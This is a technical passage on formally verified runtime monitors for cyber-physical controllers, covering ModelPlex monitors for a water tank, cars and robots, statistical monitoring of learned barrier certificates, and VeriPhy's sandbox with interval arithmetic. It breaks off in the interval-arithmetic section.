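- Somebody has proved the model safe using a loop invariant J.
- J is true in the state ν before the decision.
- The state ν̃ after the real controller has run differs from ν only in variables that ctrl also writes.
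- The formula ⟨ctrl⟩(R ∧ H) is true for the pair (ν, ν̃).

It follows that the controller model could have made the same decision, J is still true in ν̃, and the plant model can run from ν̃. Since F implies the formula in the last assumption, the theorem also covers a monitor that evaluates F.

The first conclusion follows from the state-relation lemma. For the second, H is true in ν̃, so the plant can run for zero seconds, and (ν, ν̃) is therefore a complete run of one cycle. Every cycle preserves J, so J is true in ν̃. Any state the plant model reaches from ν̃ by the next decision is also the end of a full cycle that began in ν, so J, and therefore the safety condition, is true there too.

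Checking each decision guarantees safety only if the assumption about the earlier state holds. Suppose a fault has left 1.1 litres of water in the model of the one-litre tank, and the controller requests f = −0.1. The upper limit at this level is (1 − 1.1)/2 = −0.05, so the monitor accepts the request, even though the level stays above the maximum for another second.

A machine satisfies this assumption at the start if its initial condition holds. Platzer notes that engineers can test this condition when they can measure the quantities in it, and that the machine should stay off if the test fails. After that, each cycle leaves J true for the next, provided the physical plant behaves like the model. A separate check, the model monitor, compares successive sensor readings to detect when the plant deviates from the model. In the slides for their 2014 talk, Mitsch and Platzer therefore say that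 the controller monitor alone makes unverified controllers safe "in perfect environments".

That proviso covers timing, because the plant's domain includes t ≤ ε. At 0.4 litres, the monitor accepts a flow of 0.3 litres per second, which fills the tank in two seconds. If the next decision comes after three seconds, the water has reached 1.3 litres, 0.3 more than the tank holds.

The third assumption is that the controller does not change quantities without the monitor detecting it. If faulty software overwrote the stored value of m with 2, the limit at 0.8 litres would rise from 0.1 to 0.6 and the monitor would accept the dangerous flow. Mitsch and Platzer show that the designer can guard against this by recording m as well, which adds the check m⁺ = m to the formula. They also show that variables with no bearing on the model, its safety condition or the monitor, such as the temperature of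 the water, may change freely.

The theorem in Mitsch and Platzer's 2014 version omitted the condition H, and a toy model shows why it is needed. In this model, the controller sets x := −5, the plant is {x′ = 0 & x ≥ 0}, and J is x ≥ 0. The plant's domain rules out every run of the cycle, so the claim that each cycle preserves J is vacuously true, but the controller's step still produces a state that violates J. With H in the formula, the monitor rejects this step.

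### Deriving the tank's monitor

The synthesis algorithm starts from the conjecture that the model can reach the recorded values. This is false for many recorded values, so the prover cannot prove it for all of them. The prover simplifies the conjecture as far as possible, and the algorithm keeps the conditions that remain unproved. The proof would succeed exactly when these conditions hold. A running machine supplies concrete numbers for them, and if they hold for those numbers, the proof is complete for that one decision.

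The algorithm takes the model, the variables to record and the kind of monitor to produce. It then repeats one step. If a goal still contains a program, the prover applies the matching rule of dL. If a goal is pure arithmetic, the algorithm discards it when it is true for all values and keeps it otherwise. At the end it joins the remaining goals with "and". For a controller monitor, loop elimination and skipping come first, and five rules do most of the rest:

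```
⟨α; β⟩φ         ↔   ⟨α⟩⟨β⟩φ
⟨α ∪ β⟩φ        ↔   ⟨α⟩φ ∨ ⟨β⟩φ
⟨?C⟩φ           ↔   C ∧ φ
⟨x := e⟩φ(x)    ↔   φ(e)
⟨x := ∗⟩φ(x)    ↔   ∃x φ(x)
```

The last rule turns a free choice into the question of whether a suitable value exists.

In the tank model, the stopwatch reset `t := 0` comes before the differential equation. The theorem's plant consists of the equation alone, so the reset counts here as the last step of the controller. Writing C(f) for the test −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε, the derivation is:

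```
1.  ⟨(f := ∗; ?C(f); t := 0; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})∗⟩ R
2.  ⟨f := ∗; ?C(f); t := 0; {x′ = f, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}⟩ R
3.  ⟨f := ∗; ?C(f); t := 0⟩ (R ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε)
4.  ∃f ⟨?C(f)⟩ ⟨t := 0⟩ (R ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε)
5.  ∃f (C(f) ∧ ⟨t := 0⟩ (R ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε))
6.  ∃f (C(f) ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ f = f⁺ ∧ 0 = t⁺ ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ ε)
7.  −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε ∧ x = x⁺ ∧ t⁺ = 0 ∧ x ≥ 0 ∧ 0 ≤ ε
```

Line 2 removes the loop, and line 3 skips the differential equation but keeps its domain as a condition. Lines 4 to 6 apply the rules for the free choice, the test and the assignment. Line 6 states that some f satisfies a list of conditions, one of which is f = f⁺. Only f⁺ meets that condition, so line 7 substitutes it for f and drops the quantifier. Each line from line 4 onwards is equivalent to the one before it, so only the steps to lines 2 and 3 can make the monitor stricter.

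For each decision, the monitor only has to evaluate one part of line 7, −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε, which is the model's test applied to the controller's actual choice. The rest doesn't need to be checked each time because the level does not change during an instantaneous decision, the program has just reset its stopwatch, ε is a constant that engineers can check once, and the invariant already guarantees x ≥ 0.

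With m = 1 and ε = 2, the upper limit is (1 − x)/2. The controller that always requests 0.2 then fares as follows:

| Time | Level | Upper limit for f | Requested f | Controller monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 0 l | 0.5 l/s | 0.2 l/s | accepts |
| 2 s | 0.4 l | 0.3 l/s | 0.2 l/s | accepts |
| 4 s | 0.8 l | 0.1 l/s | 0.2 l/s | refuses |

When the monitor rejects the third request, the tank still has room for 0.2 litres. If the fallback action closes both valves, the level stays at 0.8 litres, and the monitor rejects the same request in every later cycle. A fallback that chose the largest flow in the envelope, 0.1, would fill the tank exactly to the brim by the next reading. Both fallbacks are safe, so the designer can choose between them for other reasons. The monitor checks each decision separately, so if the untrusted controller requests 0.05 in the next cycle, the monitor allows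 it immediately, whereas the Simplex designs described earlier keep the backup in control for a while.

### Where the formula is less obvious

For the tank, a reader could have copied the monitor straight from the model, but Mitsch and Platzer warn that copying can introduce mistakes even here. For example, if the check also covers the plant, turning the assignment `t := 0` into the condition t⁺ = 0 would be wrong, because the stopwatch has been running since the reset. Deriving the monitor with a proof calculus rules out such mistakes. It is even more useful when the controller has several branches, whose tests and assignments affect one another.

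A controller model for the car facing the wall might offer two alternatives. It may always brake fully, and it may choose any acceleration a if the car could still stop after a full cycle at maximum acceleration A:

```
a := −B  ∪  (?S; a := ∗; ?(−B ≤ a ≤ A))

S:   d − (v·ε + A·ε²/2)  ≥  (v + A·ε)²/(2B)
```

The rule for `∪` produces one condition per branch, joined by "or". In the 2014 talk, Mitsch and Platzer illustrate the same rule with a choice between climbing and descending. Leaving the plant's domain aside, the car's monitor is

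```
a⁺ = −B  ∨  (S ∧ −B ≤ a⁺ ≤ A)
```

S is the state test from the Simplex example, so at 50 metres and 20 metres per second this monitor accepts only full braking and rejects coasting. If the model tested the stopping distance for the chosen a instead of A, the derived monitor would contain a⁺ in place of A and would accept coasting. ModelPlex can't make a cautious model more permissive, because the monitor rejects any action the model rules out.

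The derivation also does not check whether the model is safe. The seven lines for the tank never used the safety proof. With the model's first, faulty test −1 ≤ f ≤ 1, the same rules would have produced the monitor −1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ 1, which correctly checks compliance with a model that lets the tank overflow. The safety proof is needed for the theorem, which requires an invariant that every cycle preserves. That proof can come from any tool. Mitsch and Platzer reused their proofs from KeYmaera 3, an older version of the prover, and did not repeat them in KeYmaera X. Deriving the monitor, by contrast, requires a logic with diamond formulas and rules for rewriting them.

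### Costly to derive, cheap to evaluate

A computer evaluates line 7 by inserting numbers for the variables and carrying out one simple operation per operator, so the time grows in proportion to the length of the formula. A derivation has no numbers to insert and has to produce a formula that is right for every level, flow and tank size.

The hardest part is removing the quantifiers "there is" and "for all", which range over infinitely many real numbers. For the tank, the equation f = f⁺ supplied the only possible value. Where no such equation is available, the prover can use *quantifier elimination*, a procedure that turns any arithmetic formula over the real numbers into an equivalent one without quantifiers. For example, one may want to know at which levels the tank's envelope contains any flow at all. For positive ε, quantifier elimination gives

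```
∃f (−1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/ε)   ↔   x ≤ m + ε
```

The left side is a statement about infinitely many flows, while the right side can be checked with one addition and one comparison. Getting from the left side to the right can take a long time, because deciding whether an arithmetic formula is true for all real numbers takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, meaning that the exponent itself grows exponentially. ModelPlex does this computation before the machine runs, so only the simple check remains to be done during operation. *The KeYmaera X Theorem Prover*, a tutorial on the tool, calls this division of work "a major insight of ModelPlex".

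The derivation always finishes for controller models without loops of their own. Mitsch and Platzer prove this by considering what could remain when no rule applies. Any remaining assignment, test or choice would have a matching rule, and any remaining quantifier could be eliminated, so only arithmetic without quantifiers can remain. The same argument covers monitors that include the plant, provided the prover can solve the differential equations.

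Turning the formula into a running program takes one more step, because the proof is about exact real numbers. *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* points out that computers cannot directly execute computations with these, so code has to account for rounding.

### Monitors for cars and robots

The 2014 method produced the same kind of formula but took more work. Its prover, KeYmaera 3, could apply rules only to the outermost part of a goal. When the test rule turned a goal into "C and the rest", the prover split it into two separate goals. It also had to pick a value for f before it processed the rest, so it inserted a placeholder. It then derived in one of the two goals that the placeholder equals f⁺, and had to join the goals again to use this result. A person could avoid these extra steps by inserting f⁺ at the right moment. For the robot, this meant doing 68 of 98 proof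 steps by hand.

Splitting also produced nearly identical conditions in many goals. Mitsch and Platzer simplified the results with Mathematica, which was unverified, so KeYmaera 3 then had to prove the simplified monitor correct. For the robot, this took another 26,166 proof steps.

The 2016 method, built into KeYmaera X, rewrites parts of a formula in place, as in the seven lines above. It never splits the monitor across several goals, so it needs no outside simplification and no second proof. The prover justifies every rewriting step as it goes.

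Mitsch and Platzer compared the two methods on models from earlier verification projects. Besides the tank, these were an adaptive cruise control, a ground robot that avoids obstacles, and a car that adapts to changing speed limits. Size is the number of arithmetic, comparison and logical operators in the controller monitor. The durations are averages of 20 runs on a 2.4 GHz processor, presumably in seconds, though the article gives no unit.

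| Model | Control branches | Size, 2016 method | Size, 2014 method | Time, 2016 method | Time, 2014 method | 2014 method, correctness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water tank | 1 | 12 | 20 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 4.9 |
| Cruise control | 3 | 78 | 84 | 3.3 | 12.7 | over 1,000 |
| Robot | 3 | 108 | 121 | 23.4 | 23.5 | over 1,000 |
| Speed limit | 6 | 163 | 2,452 | 2.1 | 0.6 | 204.9 |

The new method needed no manual steps on any of the four models. For the first three, the difference in size is modest only after the older monitors were simplified. Before simplification, the tank's monitor was about twice as large, and the cruise control and robot monitors were about ten times as large. The older speed-limit monitor stayed at 2,452 operators, 15 times the size of the new one. Excluding manual steps, the older method derived it faster, in 0.6 against 2.1, but then needed a check that took about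 a hundred times as long as the whole new derivation.

A harder safety proof does not necessarily lead to a larger monitor. The speed-limit model has the largest monitor of the four, although its safety proof took only 410 steps, compared with 3,350 for the robot's. The speed-limit model also has the most control branches, and each branch adds its own conditions to the monitor. The 2014 evaluation included a larger controller with eight branches, for the European Train Control System. Its monitor had 153 operators after simplification, but the 2016 article gives no result for this controller with the new method.

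The time depends heavily on how the prover looks for the next rule to apply. An earlier version of the new method searched the formula from the top after every step. Its times were 72.1 for the robot and 30.4 for the speed-limit model. The version in the table works out where each rule leaves the next program to rewrite and goes straight there. It also proves frequently used combinations of rules once and reuses them. These changes made it about 3 times as fast on the robot and 14 times as fast on the speed-limit model.

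These measurements cover only the derivation. Mitsch and Platzer did not run the monitors on a car or robot, or measure how often a monitor would reject a realistic controller's actions. They did simulate the tank in Mathematica, with a maximum level of 1 and a decision every two seconds. At 4 seconds, the controller monitor detected an unsafe flow, and the fallback action drained the tank before normal operation resumed. At 12 seconds, they added an inflow of 1/20 that is not in the model. The controller monitor accepted the commanded flow because it was within the envelope. Only comparing the next water level with the model's prediction revealed the disturbance.

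## 2014 to 2018: detecting when the physical world departs from the model

A controller monitor checks each decision before the valves move, so it cannot detect how the water level changes afterwards. In the earlier example of the one-litre tank, with a reading every two seconds, the largest allowed flow at 0.8 litres is 0.1 litres per second, which fills the tank exactly by the next reading. If a worn valve lets in another 0.05 litres per second, 0.1 litres overflows by then, even though the monitor was right to accept the controller's decision.

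The safety proof doesn't cover this run, because the plant equation x′ = f has no term for the extra water. ModelPlex has two further checks for such cases. The *model monitor* compares successive sensor readings with the whole model, including the plant. The *prediction monitor* runs before the valves move and allows for a disturbance of limited size.

### Comparing each reading with the one before

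The derivation of the model monitor starts from the same formula as that of the controller monitor, ⟨(ctrl; plant)∗⟩R, and loop elimination again reduces it to one cycle. But it cannot skip the differential equation, because water has flowed between the two readings. The prover has to solve the equation instead. After T seconds the tank's level is x + f·T, so the remaining claim is that some duration T leads to the recorded level, flow and time without leaving the domain on the way. Mitsch and Platzer substitute the recorded values for f and T, eliminate the quantifier over the moments in between, and obtain:

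```
−1 ≤ f⁺ ≤ (m − x)/ε
∧  x⁺ = x + f⁺·t⁺
∧  x ≥ 0  ∧  x + f⁺·t⁺ ≥ 0
∧  0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε
```

The first line is the controller monitor. The second compares the new level with the model's prediction, the third checks the domain at both ends of the cycle, and the last detects a cycle that took too long. In the example, the model predicts 0.8 + 0.1·2 = 1 litre and the sensor shows 1.1, so the second line is false.

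The theorem for this monitor assumes that the model is safe, that the first state satisfies the initial condition, that every pair of consecutive readings passes the check, and that quantities the model never changes stay constant. Under these assumptions, the latest state is safe and satisfies the loop invariant. Each pair of readings corresponds to a run of the model, so the proof joins them into one long run from the initial state, and the model's safety proof covers all such runs. The theorem therefore establishes that the invariant holds before each decision, which the controller monitor's theorem had to assume.

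The theorem gives no guarantee once a check fails, and by then it may be too late. In the example, the water passes the one-litre mark about 1.3 seconds after the decision, and the monitor detects the deviation 0.7 seconds later.

Including the plant also makes the formula longer. The tank's model monitor has 58 operators, nearly five times as many as its controller monitor. For larger systems, Mitsch and Platzer give figures only for KeYmaera 3. Its model monitor for the cruise control had 1,111 operators, about 13 times as many as the controller monitor, and its model monitor for the speed-limit car had 19,850, about 8 times as many.

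### Leaving room for a disturbance

To prevent the overflow, a monitor has to allow for the disturbance before it happens. The designer chooses a bound δ on how far the real rate of change may differ from the model's and writes a second, less predictable plant. With J for the loop invariant and H for the plant's domain, the prediction monitor is:

```
plantδ:    t := 0; {f − δ ≤ x′ ≤ f + δ, t′ = 1 & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε}
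monitor:   ⟨ctrl⟩ (R ∧ H ∧ [plantδ] J)
```

The diamond requires that the controller model could have made this decision. The box requires that the invariant holds in every state the disturbed plant can reach within one cycle. If the invariant holds before the decision and the formula is true, the theorem guarantees that the invariant holds in all those states, including the ones between readings.

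For the tank, the level after t seconds is at most x + (f⁺ + δ)·t. This bound must not exceed m after a full cycle, so the upper limit for the flow falls from (m − x)/ε to (m − x)/ε − δ. At 0.8 litres with δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.05 instead of 0.1. With the full disturbance, the level then rises to at most 0.8 + 2·(0.05 + 0.05) = 1 litre.

The fallback action must also be safe under the disturbance. Closing both valves was safe at every level in the ideal tank, but with an extra inflow of 0.05, a tank holding more than 0.9 litres overflows within one cycle even with both valves closed. When the tank is full, only flows of −0.05 or lower pass the check, so the fallback must drain the tank.

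The guarantee holds only if δ is large enough. If the real disturbance is 0.08, a flow of 0.05 raises the level from 0.8 to 1.06 litres, and only the model monitor detects this, after it has happened. If the disturbance stays within the bound, the model monitor may still raise an alarm because the reading differs from the ideal prediction, but the fallback then starts from a safe state.

### No guarantee without a bound

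Mitsch and Platzer accept that some bound on rates of change is necessary. Suppose two readings, two seconds apart, both show 0.4 litres with the valves closed. The model monitor accepts them. The tank may have overflowed and drained again between the readings if the level can change at any speed, but if the level changes by at most 0.3 litres per second, it cannot have risen above 0.7 litres. Their argument relies on an earlier result about computing reachable states, which shows that evaluating a system at separate points approximates it to a known accuracy only if its rates of change have a known bound.

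Without a bound, the monitors still detect deviations at each reading and start the fallback as early as the readings permit. Mitsch and Platzer call this "best-effort mitigation" and distinguish it from guaranteed safety. Engineers have to estimate δ from the physical machine because they cannot derive it from the proof.

### Two alarms in a simulated tank

The model monitor runs at the start of each cycle, before the controller, and the controller monitor runs after the controller but before the tank's valves move. In the published simulation, the controller requests an excessive flow at 4 seconds, and the controller monitor detects the request before it takes effect. The model monitor alone would have detected it one cycle later, after the water had flowed in.

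The unmodelled inflow begins at 12 seconds. At 14 seconds, the model monitor detects that the new level does not match the prediction, and the fallback takes over again. The level stays below the maximum, but no theorem guaranteed that it would, because the simulation had no prediction monitor. Mitsch and Platzer note that the disturbance in this run was small enough for the fallback to keep the tank safe.

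### Which violations the fallback can undo

The sandbox, the verified program around the controller, can always discard a rejected decision because no valve has moved yet. When a model check fails, the water is already in the tank, and no monitor can change that. In his lecture slides, Platzer therefore pairs a rejected decision with an override, but a mismatch in the plant only with the "best fallback".

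Mitsch and Platzer (2018), in *Verified Runtime Model Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems*, prove a theorem for each case. They define a fallback as any program whose actions would all pass the controller monitor. The first theorem states that if the invariant held before a rejected decision and the fallback replaces that decision, the invariant holds in every state the plant model can then reach.

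The second theorem concerns three successive readings, where the step from the first to the second fits the model and the step from the second to the third does not. If the fallback had acted at the second reading, the invariant would hold in every state that the plant model could reach from there. Draining the tank at the second reading, 0.8 litres, would have been safe, but the alarm comes only at the third, 1.1 litres. In a physical system "there is no way of reverting time", as Mitsch and Platzer write, whereas ordinary software can often stop at an error and let the surrounding code deal with it.

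The second theorem, "model violation recoverability", is therefore weaker than its name suggests. It establishes that the fallback would have been the right response at the last reading that fitted the model, and it assumes that the plant follows the model once the fallback takes over. It does not guarantee recovery from the state in which the alarm occurs. If the third reading had been 0.95 litres, the invariant would still hold, and draining the tank would keep it safe. A prediction monitor with a correct bound ensures that the alarm occurs while the invariant still holds.

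### A monitor that never stops alarming

With an exact model, the model monitor would probably raise an alarm at almost every reading, because its second line requires the measured level to equal the prediction and no real sensor is that exact. The machine would then run almost entirely on fallback actions. Mitsch and Platzer concede that monitors for exact models are likely to trigger the fallback "rather often". They say designers should write the ordinary errors of sensors, clocks and valves into the model, so that only unexpected deviations trigger the fallback. If alarms remain frequent, they take this as a sign that the model is inadequate and needs revision.

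For the tank, the extended model looks like this:

```
(xs := ∗; ?(x − u ≤ xs ≤ x + u);
 f := ∗;  ?(−1 ≤ f ≤ (1 − c)·(m − xs − u)/(d·ε));
 t := 0;  {x′ ≤ f·d, t′ ≥ 1 − c & x ≥ 0 ∧ t ≤ ε})∗
```

The controller no longer receives the true level x, only a reading xs that may be off by up to u. An inflow may be stronger than requested by a factor of up to d. The controller's clock may run slow by up to c, so a cycle that should last ε seconds can last ε/(1 − c). The model lets the tank drain at any speed, so it also covers a leak.

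Each allowance makes the controller's envelope smaller. With a reading of 0.8 litres, m = 1 and ε = 2, the upper limit for the flow changes as follows:

| Error written into the model | Largest allowed flow |
|---|---|
| None | 0.100 l/s |
| Clock up to 5 percent slow | 0.095 l/s |
| Inflow up to 10 percent too strong | 0.091 l/s |
| Sensor off by up to 0.02 litres | 0.090 l/s |
| All three | 0.078 l/s |

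The model monitor, on the other hand, becomes more permissive. Suppose only the inflow is uncertain, by up to 10 percent, and the controller requests 0.09 litres per second when the level is 0.8 litres. The exact model accepts only 0.98 litres as the next reading, while the extended model accepts any level up to 0.998 litres. The extended model would therefore not detect a leak, but missing a leak is harmless as long as overflowing is the only danger.

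The form of the allowance matters as well as its size. In this model the error is a percentage of the requested flow, so it does not cover the constant extra inflow of 0.05 from the earlier example. When both valves are closed, the model predicts that the level cannot rise.

An inequality such as x′ ≤ f·d has no single solution that the prover can substitute. Mitsch and Platzer use the fact that any level reachable with a constant disturbance is also reachable with a fluctuating one. The monitor therefore only has to check whether some constant, average disturbance and clock error within the bounds could have produced the readings. Quantifier elimination then turns this condition into plain arithmetic.

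In 2018 Mitsch and Platzer added another relaxation, for plants whose equations have no solution the prover can use. A safety proof for such a plant usually shows only that the motion stays within certain regions. The new monitor checks these regions instead of the exact path, which is sound because the proof doesn't use the exact path either. For example, in a model of two aircraft that must avoid each other, the proof depends on a combination of their relative position and heading that stays constant during each manoeuvre. The monitor compares this combination before and after each cycle and accepts any motion that preserves it.

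### Checking quantities that no sensor shows

The same work addresses variables that the machine can't measure. When a car's wheels slip, its actual acceleration differs from the requested one, and only the change in speed reveals this. Mitsch and Platzer therefore model the actual acceleration as an unknown value within Δ of the requested one. The monitor checks only that at least one value within this bound is consistent with all the sensor readings.

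In the tank, the unknown is the true flow. After quantifier elimination, the comparison of levels becomes

```
|x⁺ − (x + f⁺·t⁺)|  ≤  Δ·t⁺
```

With Δ = 0.05 and a requested flow of 0.05, the monitor accepts any level from 0.8 to 1 litre two seconds after a reading of 0.8. The theorem guarantees that the invariant still holds, provided the invariant does not mention the unknown flow. The theorem also requires a safety proof for the model with the disturbance included, and that proof works only if the envelope allows a flow of at most 0.05 at 0.8 litres. The prediction monitor requires the same limit.

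An inexact sensor is harder to handle, because neither the state before the cycle nor the state after it is known. Let ŷ be a reading that differs from the true value y by at most Δ. Here α stands for one cycle, including the next measurement, and R compares only what the machine can measure. The monitor is then

```
∃y ( |y − ŷ| ≤ Δ  ∧  ⟨α⟩ ∃y⁺ R )
```

The condition is true if some actual value consistent with the first reading could lead to some actual value consistent with the second. If the tank's sensor may be off by up to 0.02 litres and water flows in at 0.05 litres per second for two seconds, a reading of 0.80 litres can be followed by any reading from 0.86 to 0.94.

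This alone does not establish safety, because the true level may not be the one that makes the formula true. The proof done in advance must therefore show that if the invariant holds for *every* level within Δ of the reading before a cycle, it also holds for every level within Δ of the reading afterwards. Then a passed check implies that the invariant holds for the true level. This requires that the sensor's error never exceed its stated bound. Mitsch and Platzer leave sensor faults to other methods that combine several sensors.

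### Slow drift

Checking readings in pairs can miss small discrepancies that add up, because each check again allows the true value to be anywhere within the sensor error. Over n steps, the true value can move away from the model's prediction by up to 2Δ(n + 1) without any single pair failing.

Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with one aircraft measuring another's speed, which the model assumes is constant. Suppose the sensor may be off by up to 0.1 and successive readings are 0.50, 0.58, 0.66 and 0.74. Two readings of the same speed can differ by up to 0.2, so each consecutive pair is consistent with a constant speed. But the first reading implies a true speed of at most 0.60 and the last implies at least 0.64, so no constant speed fits all four.

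The remedy is to store the lowest and highest true speeds that all readings so far allow, instead of the readings themselves. After three readings the range is 0.56 to 0.60. No speed in that range fits the fourth reading, so the monitor raises the alarm. If the true value changes over time, as a water level does, the monitor shifts the range by the change that the model predicts. A further theorem guarantees that the invariant holds as long as this monitor passes, provided the range never widens from one step to the next.

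Uncertainty increases the computation needed to derive the monitors. For a ground robot with inexact sensors, the formula had 513 operators before quantifier elimination and 10,980 afterwards, partly because the program that simplifies the result hit its time limit. The elimination took 1,142 seconds, even after Mitsch and Platzer had split the problem into smaller parts.

They also measured how often the monitors were right in simulations with random disturbances. With exact sensors, the monitors classified every step correctly. With inexact sensors, the tank's monitor accepted 93 percent of the steps it should have accepted, and 94 percent of the steps it accepted were correct. For a train controller, the figures were 98 and 100 percent. Some false alarms therefore remain even when the model includes sensor error, and that error can also hide a small deviation.

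### Testing statistically whether a certificate still holds

These monitors need a strict bound on every error and react to the first reading outside it. Random disturbances often have no natural bound, and a single odd reading may mean little. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that instead collects evidence over many readings and limits the probability of a false alarm.

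The monitor checks a barrier certificate that a program has learned from data. For a system with random disturbances, this is a function B that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not rise on average from one step to the next. If B is 0.02 at the start, the system stays safe with at least 98 percent probability. This guarantee no longer holds if the real system differs from the training data in a way that makes B rise on average.

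The test works like a series of bets against the certificate. A score M starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by a factor:

```
M := M · (1 + λ · (change in B))
```

The monitor chooses the stake λ before each step, using only past observations, and keeps it small enough that the score M can't become negative. For example, with λ = 5, a rise in B from 0.10 to 0.13 multiplies M by 1.15. An isolated rise has little effect, but persistent rises compound. If the certificate is valid, M does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 1/α during a run is at most α. To keep false alarms to at most 5 percent of runs, the monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 20.

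In simulations with a valid certificate, the alarm rate was at most 0.9 percent from any starting state, below the 5 percent limit. With an invalid certificate for another system, the rate exceeded the limit from 79 percent of the starting states.

Cao and colleagues also tested the method on a robot arm controlled by a large neural network. They introduced faults such as rotated commands or a constant push on the hand, and counted a run as unsafe if the arm left its permitted workspace. With no intervention, 83 of 180 faulty runs were unsafe. Stopping the arm when an alarm was raised reduced this to 19. They lowered the alarm threshold early in each run, which raises the guaranteed limit on false alarms from 10 percent to about 27 percent, although there were no alarms in the fault-free runs. With a constant threshold and a limit of 10 percent, 40 of the faulty runs were unsafe. In some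 of the runs that the monitor failed to stop, the arm left the workspace within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had built up to raise an alarm.

The test needs no model of the plant, but it gives a different kind of assurance from ModelPlex. It limits how often a valid certificate triggers an alarm, but it does not limit missed detections of an invalid one, so a run without an alarm does not prove that the certificate holds. It also cannot detect a system that leaves the safe region after one reading and returns before the next. Cao and colleagues leave that problem to future work, whereas the prediction monitor covers the time between readings by assuming a bound on the disturbance.

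## 2018 to 2019: from the formula to verified machine code

ModelPlex produces a formula about exact real numbers, but ordinary processors round. In standard floating-point arithmetic, for example, 0.1 + 0.7 comes out slightly below 0.8, so the test 0.1 + 0.7 < 0.8 passes even though the two sides are equal. A monitor that makes this mistake at the edge of its envelope accepts an action the model forbids. Someone also has to write the loop that calls the monitor and applies the fallback action, and a compiler has to translate that loop into machine code, but the safety theorem covers neither step.

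*VeriPhy* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2018) closed most of this gap with an automatic tool of the same name. The tool takes a hybrid program with a finished safety proof and generates machine code for the sandbox around the untrusted controller. Programmers can write the controller itself in any language.

### A robot in a corridor

The main example is a small robot that drives towards an obstacle such as a wall. Its distance from the obstacle is d, its speed is v, its top speed is V, and ε is again the longest control cycle. The robot must keep d ≥ 0.

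```
ctrl:    ((?(d ≥ ε·V); v := ∗; ?(0 ≤ v ≤ V))  ∪  v := 0);  t := 0
plant:   {d′ = −v, t′ = 1 & t ≤ ε}
```

The controller can always stop the robot, but it can choose another speed only if the robot has room for a full cycle at top speed. The model lets the speed change instantly, which is roughly accurate for a slow robot with good brakes. The safety condition d ≥ 0 is also the loop invariant, because the robot covers at most ε·V in one cycle.

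From this model, ModelPlex derives the controller monitor:

```
((d ≥ ε·V ∧ 0 ≤ v⁺ ≤ V)  ∨  v⁺ = 0)
∧  t⁺ = 0  ∧  d⁺ = d  ∧  ε ≥ 0  ∧  V ≥ 0
```

The first line has one alternative for each branch of the controller. The second line requires that the controller has reset the clock and left the distance reading unchanged, and that the two constants are not negative.

Suppose the longest cycle is 0.5 seconds and the top speed is 0.4 metres per second, so ε·V is 0.2 metres. At a distance of 0.25 metres, the monitor accepts any speed from 0 to 0.4 metres per second. At 0.15 metres, the condition d ≥ ε·V is false and the monitor accepts only v⁺ = 0. It rejects even a speed of 0.1 metres per second, which would cover only 5 centimetres in the longest cycle, because the model's test uses the top speed instead of the requested one.

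### The sandbox loop

VeriPhy places this monitor inside a larger hybrid program. For the corridor robot, the program is:

```
1   V := ∗; ε := ∗; d := ∗; t := ∗;
    ?(d ≥ 0 ∧ V ≥ 0 ∧ ε ≥ 0);
2   (  t⁺ := ∗; v⁺ := ∗; d⁺ := d;
3      ( ?ctrlMon  ∪  (t⁺ := 0; v⁺ := 0) );
4      t := t⁺; v := v⁺;
5      d⁺ := ∗; t⁺ := ∗;
6      ?(0 ≤ t⁺ ≤ ε ∧ d⁺ ≥ v·(ε − t⁺));
7      d := d⁺; t := t⁺
8   )∗
```

Line 1 reads the constants and the first sensor values, then checks the precondition of the safety theorem. Line 2 calls the untrusted controller. Its output appears as arbitrary numbers, so the proof covers every speed the controller might return.

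On line 3, the sandbox can either keep the controller's output, if it passes the monitor (`ctrlMon`), or apply the fallback action, which stops the robot. The fallback has no test of its own, so the sandbox may stop the robot even when the controller's choice was safe. This is useful when rounding makes the monitor's test uncertain.

Line 4 sends the chosen speed to the motors. Line 5 reads the sensors again, and the new values are also arbitrary in the proof. Line 6 is the *plant monitor*, VeriPhy's counterpart of the model monitor. Line 7 stores the readings for the next cycle, and line 8 repeats the loop.

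Like Mitsch and Platzer's relaxed model monitor, the plant monitor checks only what the safety proof relies on, which here is that the robot has enough room left for the rest of a full-length cycle. Suppose a full cycle lasts 0.5 seconds, and the robot starts with 0.25 metres of room, drives at 0.3 metres per second and takes its next reading after 0.4 seconds. The model predicts a reading of exactly 0.13 metres, but the monitor accepts any reading of at least 0.03 metres, because the robot can travel only another 0.03 metres in the remaining 0.1 seconds. It rejects a reading of 0.02 metres, as well as any reading taken after more than 0.5 seconds.

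Bohrer and colleagues use three facts to prove that the sandbox is safe. First, the model allows any output that passes the controller monitor. Second, the fallback action always passes that monitor when the loop invariant holds. Third, if both monitors pass, the invariant holds again at the next reading. For the robot, the third fact follows directly from line 6, because v·(ε − t⁺) is never negative.

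The sandbox replaces the differential equation with arbitrary readings and the test in line 6, so the theorem about this program covers the distance only at each reading, and only as long as the plant monitor passes. A real robot can't discard a run when that test fails, so VeriPhy's generated program leaves the loop, reports a violation and returns control to the user's code, which can attempt an unverified recovery.

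### Arithmetic with a third truth value

To run the sandbox, VeriPhy replaces each real number with an *interval*, a pair of 32-bit whole numbers with the true value between them. It rounds lower bounds down and upper bounds up, so the interval always contains the exact result.

Suppose a program stores distances in whole centimetres, the robot must be at least 20 centimetres from a wall to keep driving, and the true distance is 19.6. Ordinary rounding gives 20, so the test passes, and at top speed the robot can hit the wall. Interval arithmetic stores the distance as [19, 20]. The lower end fails the test and the upper end passes it, so the result is "unknown".

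| Interval for d | Result of d ≥ 20 |
|---|---|
| [20, 21] | true |
| [19, 20] | unknown |
| [18, 19] | false |

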